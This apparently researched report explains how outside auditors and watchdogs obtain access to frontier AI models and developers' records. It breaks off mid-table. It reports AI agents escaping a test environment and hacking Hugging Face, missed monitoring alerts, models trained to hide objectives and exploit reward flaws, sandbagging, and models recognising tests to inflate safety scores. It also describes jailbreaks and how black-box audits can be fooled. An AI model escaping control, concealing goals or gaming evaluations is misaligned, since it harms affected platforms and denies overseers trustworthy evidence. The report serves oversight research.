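# How outside auditors and watchdogs get access to frontier AI models and evidence about their developers

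## What counts as evidence about an AI developer, and who holds it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies mostly sell the use of their best models, not the models themselves. A customer types a request, the company's servers run it and send back an answer, and the weights (the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does) stay with the company. The company also holds the records of how its staff tested each new model for dangerous abilities, argued about the results and decided whether to release it. Outsiders usually learn about this from a system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model.

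Developers base their public safety claims on those records. Several kinds of outside groups try to check these claims, and they differ considerably in what they can see and what they may publish.

### Who does the looking

Evaluators, including private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, test a model or review a developer's safety evidence. They usually work by agreement with the developer, which picks the evaluator and often sees the findings before anyone else. METR takes no fee for such assessments, but its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident at OpenAI, discloses that the investigators used free model credits worth roughly $400,000. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

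An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the developer's own policy, and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. In finance, the audited company commonly pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a cautionary example; it paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In January 2026 they wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Evaluators are easily confused with auditors. In May 2024 METR's founder, Barnes, published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because some people had mistaken METR's early tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for audits.

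Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund them, and they answer to their governments. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, but by arrangement with the companies, so in practice they too have needed consent. A state attorney general, by contrast, can issue subpoenas.

A watchdog looks for evidence of risky or unlawful conduct without needing the developer's consent. It appoints itself, finds its own money and reports to the public. Examples include the Midas Project, a US nonprofit, and AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, which features AI Lab Watch, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI broke a newly published policy in 2025. But because a watchdog is independent, it usually begins with the same material as everyone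 else.

### Evidence about a model and evidence about an organisation

Model evidence shows what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers get it by running the model, and a second team with the same model can repeat the test. Organisational evidence consists of documents, logs, decisions and testimony that show what the developer's staff knew and what the company did, including any tests it skipped or promises it broke. This evidence concerns past events, so testers can't recreate it by running an experiment, and the only copy may be on the developer's servers.

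Evidence about a model can be reassuring even when the company behaves badly elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole developer by the part that an assessor happened to examine. For example, a developer may put strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model internally with fewer. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) got out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. About 95% of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Tests of OpenAI's public products would not have covered that model.

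Access to a model comes in degrees. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. The tester might ask the model to find the flaw in each of a hundred programs and count the successes. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The tester might read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and find that the model had spotted a flaw but left it out of its answer. White-box access lets the tester inspect or change the model's internals. The tester could then fine-tune (retrain) a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and run the test again.

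Access to a developer's documents and staff is separate from access to its models, and a tester can have a lot of one and none of the other. A tester with access to documents and staff might read the emails in which a manager approved a release, then ask the engineer who ran the safety tests whether they were finished by then.

Writers define these levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the chain of thought as grey-box access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that black-box testers sometimes see it too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a business has when it deploys another company's model. Readers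 therefore learn little from the phrase "grey-box access" unless the testers list what they saw.

In the same paper, the typical white-box investigator is the developer examining its own system, while the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after the event and needs the developer's cooperation to get any further. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and ordinary users often observe behaviour that never turned up in controlled tests.

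### Four claims and the material that would settle them

The table lists four claims that developers commonly make, or that others make on their behalf, and the evidence that bears on each.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X" | Repeated failure by skilled testers who had time, versions without safeguards and the right to fine-tune; even this gives confidence, never proof | One success that others can repeat | The developer holds the weights and the versions without safeguards; any customer can test the released product |
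| "We followed our safety framework" | The framework as it stood on the day, dated test results, the release decision, and staff accounts that agree with them | A required step that nobody took, or a release that came before the test | The developer holds the internal records; the framework and system card are public |
| "The incident was contained" | Complete logs from the developer and from every affected party that agree on when it began, how far it spread and when it ended | Activity outside the stated dates, or on systems missing from the developer's account | The developer, the victims and any police force they called |
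| "We monitor our internal agents" | Records of which agents the monitoring covered, what alerts it raised, who read them and what they did next | An alert that staff did not follow up, or an outsider who noticed the trouble first | The developer, almost alone; victims hold traces of whatever reached them |

A claim that a model lacks an ability is hard to confirm, because a failed test may only mean that the tester didn't draw the ability out. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative. They warn that someone testing only the commercial product is especially likely to get one, since safeguards can hide what the model could do and query limits can leave too little data. A careful evaluator therefore reports something narrower than the claim. In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for a basic audit, three weeks of testing through the ordinary interface found no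 evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Refuting a claim of inability is much easier, and a watchdog with a paid account can sometimes do it.

Public documents can also be strong evidence against a developer's claim that it followed its safety framework, which is its published statement of which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish and follow one. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model on four risks, including loss of control, and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project then read the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the cards mentioned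 the tiers. OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance, and it had published assessments of the models under a separate framework.

The Midas Project needed nobody's permission to make that comparison, and it seems sound as a check on what OpenAI published. But it can't show whether staff assigned tiers internally and left them out of the cards. It is also hard to catch a developer breaking its own rules when it has written them vaguely. Fortune (2026) covered an earlier dispute, in February, over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards before the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the text, but conceded that the text was ambiguous.

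Claims about containment are unusual because people outside the developer hold some of the evidence. Hugging Face had its own forensic record of the July attack, which The Decoder put at roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI later disclosed compromised credentials on four other platforms. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did not try to certify containment and could not have done so. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, and the scope excluded both OpenAI's remediation plans and checking the claims in its own report on the incident.

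Outsiders depend on the developer for nearly all evidence about monitoring, and the same case shows why the existence of alerts proves little. Jackson and Ford list the signs that OpenAI missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 another team, following up an automated security flag, found more evidence of the same activity. An outage on July 5 set off a formal security incident. The attack on Hugging Face came on July 11, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening. Part of the monitoring worked, so the company could truthfully have said in early July that it monitored its agents. The failure was in what people did with the alerts, and evidence of that is organisational.

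The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The complaint gives only the state's side, but if its account of the subpoena responses is accurate, even an official with legal powers had not yet seen the internal records that would settle the matter.

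### Checking a claim and searching for wrongdoing

Verification starts with a claim by the developer. The verifier asks for the supporting evidence, tests a sample of it and reports whether the claim holds up. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessment largely in these terms. An outsider may re-run the company's tests, review its methods or trace the reasoning from results to a safety conclusion. Some assessors bring their own methods, but in the Forum's account the developer decides when to engage them and how deep the assessment goes. The Forum acknowledges that documents show how a company designed its safeguards, which may differ from how they operate.

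An adversarial investigation starts from a suspicion, often about something the developer has said nothing about. The investigator needs to be free to choose the scope, because misconduct is likely to lie outside what a company would offer for inspection. The late-May sighting at OpenAI, for instance, fell a month before the period METR could examine. The investigator also needs to be free to choose the timing, because logs expire, staff leave and models go on sale. Finally, the investigator needs to be free to publish, or they may establish the facts and be unable to tell anyone.

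Even an audit done in good faith may not give a watchdog the evidence it needs. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together and fix problems before the results are published. That is good for safety, but a report on the repaired system may not show how long a flaw had existed or who knew about it. They also think that audits at the two lower levels of their four-level scale can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception, and that financial audits have a weak record of catching it too. In January 2026, they judged the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

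There is still a good case for verification. It can support a positive finding, such as that a company ran the tests it described, whereas a watchdog that finds no problems has not shown that none exist. Developers also have real reasons to hesitate before opening their records to people who are free to publish anything they find. Charnock and colleagues list leaks of trade secrets, exposure of weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and the staff time that supervision takes, though they think safeguards from other industries could probably deal with most of this. Cooperation also lets a company correct factual mistakes, which matters when the evidence is technical and a public accusation is hard to withdraw. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, show that testers can be adversarial while working for the company they test, although the client still decides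 which systems they attack.

### Five routes to the evidence

Outsiders get this material in five ways. Anyone with an account can test a public product and compare its behaviour with what the developer has published. A developer can agree to give chosen evaluators earlier or deeper access, on terms that it sets or negotiates. Statutes can compel disclosure, as SB 53 does for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Fortune (2026). Courts and records requests can force the release of documents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five developers, relies heavily on press reports, but it may obtain internal files if it reaches discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. Employees can describe what they saw, including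 decisions that nobody wrote down.

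## How much access does an outside tester need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. As far as the public knew at the time, outsiders had tested the leading closed models only in this way, with the help of a few documents. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021 Google told the European Union, then drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

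They objected that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). Other kinds of access each add something:

- With the weights, a tester can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose the worry is that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only compare sample conversations. If nothing in the activations separates conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.
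- Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output. A tester can follow them towards an input that makes the model fail, which is much faster than guessing.
- Fine-tuning brings out abilities that safety training has hidden. A small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training, so the tester learns what a thief, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could get out of it.
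- Documentation, such as code, training data and internal test results, tells a tester where to look. Someone who knows which tests the company has already run can spend the time on different ones, and can trace a fault back to a dataset or a decision.

The paper concedes that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones, and that the tools for interpreting activations were imperfect. It also acknowledges that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model and then trying the results on the closed one. The paper surveys techniques but does not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

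### Measuring what access buys

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing job. They varied the probe's access to the target model, the number of queries it got, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, then the model's hidden layers (successive stages of its computation), working back from the output towards the input. They trained a probe 64 times for every combination and compared the results on three jobs.

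One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and tested the probes on classifiers that hadn't been used to train them. Inside access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, and an auditor who collects enough of them can measure it. For questions of this kind, the results support Google's position fairly well.

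Access to only the yes-or-no output works much less well for detecting manipulated answers. Here, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flips but still looks plausible. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this test and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no output stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

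So access was decisive here, although those gains only bring the average to about 0.7. That average includes auditors with a single query per model, and results improved with more queries, up to about 100. This is probably the most important result for a watchdog, because it concerns an auditor whom the developer is trying to fool.

The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The probe received a question and the model's reply, but not the model's instruction to be truthful or to deceive. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

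| What the probe could see | 100 example conversations | 3,000 example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer raised probe scores slightly more than using thirty times as many examples did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept helping noticeably. A regulator who based an access rule on results from Gemma might therefore require too little access for Mistral.

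These scores make the probes look better than they are, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of lie. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. In one of the new settings, a model picked a wrong answer to a hazardous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. The probes did no better than chance there on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and on both models they did worse with full access than with word probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail made the probes overfit to the lies they were trained on. An auditor who suspects a frontier model of deception usually won't know in advance what form the deception takes, so 0.67 seems the more relevant number.

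It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. The classifiers took only five inputs each, the lies came from a benchmark, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. A better method might get more from the same access, so the scores are a lower bound on what that access allows. The grid left out fine-tuning, training data and documents, which make up much of the 2024 argument. The study does support its recommendation that regulators decide what an audit is for and then specify access, data and computing power together.

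### Finding something that someone has hidden

A stricter test of access is to give a model a hidden objective and see who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to a discovery, while the team limited to ordinary queries failed.

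People who want deeper access often cite this game. The result supports their case, but only one team lacked that access. The other teams got the weights and training data together, so the result can't show which mattered more. Someone who can read the training data may find the secret there without looking inside the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, ran a much larger version with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

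With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but slightly reduced it on the models with the strongest training against confession. One tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

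This result counts against the idea that more access is always better. But part of the problem was the agent, which sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, so stronger agents may do better. The experiment also used behaviours planted in a single base model, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. Even black-box work may take more than a paid account. The most successful tools needed control over how the model's text begins or is formatted, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so a tester may need the developer's help.

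Black-box methods also depend heavily on what a model says. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes another set of audits on models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often a black-box auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79. In a separate 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

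### Time and information

Access to the model is only part of what a tester needs. Charnock and colleagues treat it as one of three things to negotiate, together with information about the model and the time allowed. They were trying to give some content to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks the developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without spelling out what that involves. They propose three access levels, which describe what a tester receives. (The four-level scale of Brundage and colleagues is different; it grades how much assurance an audit gives.)

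| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standing in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, chain of thought, versions without safety training, filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds word probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the tester's data | Adds a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
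| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning, direct access to safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Beyond current practice |

Outside evaluators have often had less access than even the first level calls for. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that broke, so they find only the obvious problems. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was publicly known to have tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

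Developers have reasons to limit access. An outsider can sometimes work out a model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities alone, and gradients and activations reveal more. A month of testing can also delay a release. Charnock and colleagues still think the second level is "clearly within reach", because testers can work through an interface that leaves the weights on the company's servers.

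They also argue that one kind of access doesn't really replace another. A backdoor may be very hard to find with queries alone, even for someone who has read the whole training dataset. Goyal and colleagues describe access, data and computing power as partly interchangeable, but their own figures suggest that one can be a poor substitute for another. Extra queries replaced inside access when the question was about average outputs, but they didn't help an auditor who saw only manipulated yes-or-no answers.

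### What 10,000 clean answers rule out

Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 queries and sees no failure. How bad could the model still be?

Let p be the share of queries on which the model fails. If the tester picks n queries independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

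Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 10,000 clean queries, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. On a service that answers a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish the two. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need about three billion clean queries, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

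Even this modest bound holds only if the test queries are a fair sample of what real users send and the tester notices every failure. Good testers often break the first assumption on purpose by hunting for the inputs most likely to cause trouble. This finds failures faster, but if they find none, the formula doesn't apply. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of black-box queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

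### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews research finding that frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance. Models that remark on being tested also tend to refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores.

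The bound can become much weaker if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 queries are then evidence about ordinary use, so the bound rises to 3/1,000, and the service could be failing three million times a day. If the model recognises every test, a clean run is no evidence about ordinary use. In general the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − r)), where n is the number of queries and r is the share that the model recognises as tests, which the tester doesn't know.

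Developers themselves have had trouble telling whether test results represent real behaviour. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic assumed that the model had also recognised many tests without saying so, and did not trust the results.

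It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had little or no effect on their answers. Such a remark is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse unobserved.

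Deeper access helps here, which may be the best current argument for it. A tester who can read the chain of thought will catch the remarks. A tester with access to the activations can also look for recognition that the model doesn't put into words, try to suppress it, and run the test again. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, found that what a model represents internally, what it says, and how it responds when researchers alter its activations don't reliably match. A tester who checks only one of these could still be wrong about r.

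### What the model can't show about the company

An auditor with a model's weights, unlimited queries and a year to use them could say a great deal about what the model does, but would still have no organisational evidence about its developer.

Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in the last weeks before release, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one customers get. An auditor needs deployment records to check whether the two match.

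Intent is even harder to establish. Suppose the auditor finds that a model quietly favours its maker's products. Something in training caused this, and the training data may show what. But the model would look much the same whether an executive ordered the bias, an engineer introduced it by mistake and nobody noticed, or staff noticed the mistake and released the model anyway. The auditor can tell these cases apart only by examining the company's records and talking to its staff.

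Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that documents can show why a developer made its choices and how it responded to its own findings. What an auditor can learn this way depends on which documents it gets, and a summary from the developer is a weak substitute. Charnock and colleagues report that in one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not have learned what those results were through more access to the model.

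## What can outsiders learn from public products without permission?

Anyone with a credit card can open an account with a frontier developer and test its products. Some companies also publish their models' weights, which people can download and run on their own machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven developers and found that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models by July 2025, while Google and xAI had done so only for weaker models.

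An outside tester who downloads a model gets white-box access, has no account to lose, and keeps a copy that never changes, so another team can repeat the test years later. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that independent testers concentrated on Meta's Llama models partly because Meta couldn't cut off their access for breaking its usage policy. But the results apply only to the model tested. A company that publishes weights can also attach conditions. Under the Llama 2 licence, for example, users lost their right to the model if they used its outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

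To learn about a closed model, outsiders have to use the product that the developer sells.

### Three findings and what came of them

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated response, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and xAI may have fixed the problem without saying so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies leave such reports unanswered because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence.

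A few weeks later, people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports of at least 20,000 such images from December 25 onwards. The problem seems to have been reported by users rather than caught by xAI's own checks. xAI said it would suspend people who made the images, but Davidson and colleagues had seen no real intervention by January 12, when they wrote. By then the European Commission had called the images illegal, and the UK regulator Ofcom was launching an investigation.

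The third case had much larger consequences. Within days of Anthropic launching Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off access because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. It still complied and withdrew Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all users. Fable 5 was back on sale by July. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks and planned a reporting programme for researchers.

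Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and outsiders couldn't test its account because nobody could use the model. Still, the three cases suggest that a developer's response depends heavily on who else is paying attention. No person replied to a report about chemical weapons, but a disputed report about software flaws led to two models going offline.

### What gets in the way

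The first obstacle is the companies' terms of use. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Testing guardrails usually means trying to breach them, so even safety research of this kind breaks those rules. Other clauses restrict researchers unintentionally. OpenAI barred uses for national security or intelligence without its review and approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic barred systems that infer people's emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Google had spread its rules over so many documents that it was hard to tell which ones applied.

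A developer can enforce its terms by closing the tester's account. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but they describe one case. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, who had helped show that its product reproduced copyrighted images. It gave him no warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening another account is difficult when a company also blocks the tester's credit card and email address.

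Nobody has published a count of such suspensions, and the same paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Fear of losing an account may do more damage than suspension itself, because researchers need the same account for their other work. In informal discussions described in the paper, researchers said they chose tamer topics or shared results only with close contacts. These researchers had all decided to do safety research anyway, so the sample leaves out anyone who was deterred completely.

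Automatic refusals are a growing problem for people who test dangerous abilities. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Anthropic says it expects them to block activities including penetration testing, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and bug bounties. They also block many harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A tester learns little about the model from such a refusal, and may not be able to tell whether the classifiers, the model or the app refused. To find out what the model could do, the tester has to get past the classifiers, which again raises the problem with the terms.

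Even a successful test may be hard to repeat. Developers can change a model or its filters while a study is under way, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to experience. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that the same input may produce a different answer each time, so its staff can't tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred tries.

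If a failure happens once in a hundred tries, someone who repeats the prompt 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. If the developer has changed the model in the meantime, even 300 tries without a failure won't show whether the original report was right. A good report therefore gives the date, the exact system and how often the failure occurred.

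Testing on this scale costs money, as METR's reliance on free credits in the OpenAI case suggests. Some developers give researchers credits for their public models, either directly or through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that shares computing resources with academics. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these subsidies but found that researcher programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Credits therefore help researchers pay for testing, but they also give the developer a say in who does it.

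Some models aren't on sale, including the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer can also withdraw a model overnight, as the Fable 5 case showed. Outsiders need the developer's agreement to test such models.

### Could a developer sue?

In the United States, a developer could try three kinds of legal claim against a tester. One is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which covers people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose.

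A paying customer who sends a forbidden prompt seems to be in a similar position. But the Court did not decide whether a written rule, without a technical barrier, can put part of a system off limits. A tester who opens a new account after a ban probably faces greater risk.

In 2022 the Justice Department also announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also defines the research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing for political bias or dangerous advice.

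Copyright law is a second possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear whether talking a chatbot out of a refusal counts. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, and in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused it on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't help. The refusal left AI researchers without explicit protection, though the Office's reasoning suggests that section 1201 isn't their main problem.

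A developer's simplest legal claim against an outside tester is breach of contract, since the tester accepted the terms of service. The developer might struggle to show that a few thousand paid queries had cost it anything, but even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small nonprofit. Companies sometimes treat probing as an attack. When OpenAI asked a court in 2024 to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

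No company can protect a tester from prosecution for making illegal material. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so testing whether an image model can produce them would require permission from the government.

Outside testers have little more certainty in Europe. EU and UK online safety laws provide for researcher access to platform data, but Davidson and colleagues found it unclear whether these laws cover language models. Testers may also have to settle disputes far from home, since DeepSeek's terms specify Hangzhou, China, and xAI's specify Texas.

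### From safe harbour to shared reports

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms that conflicted with the research. The researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

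Under the technical safe harbour, developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers and would reinstate any accounts they had suspended by mistake. Either an independent body would approve researchers in advance, or the company would run an open appeals process after a suspension. The paper also argued that a company should not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety.

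Researchers who have protection still need to know where to send what they find. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a plan by 34 authors for handling the reports. The plan retained the promise not to sue and added a standard form, rewards for a wider range of flaws, and a central office to pass each report to every company affected. The office matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so telling only one company leaves the rest exposed. It would also set a date after which the public could learn about the flaw.

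FLARE-AI, an online tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, launched in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. At launch, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The tool can spare researchers from filling in a dozen forms, but developers can still ignore the reports.

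### What developers offer in 2026

The table summarises the main developers' arrangements, mostly as they stood between May and August 2026.

| Developer | Security bugs | Jailbreaks and other safety findings |
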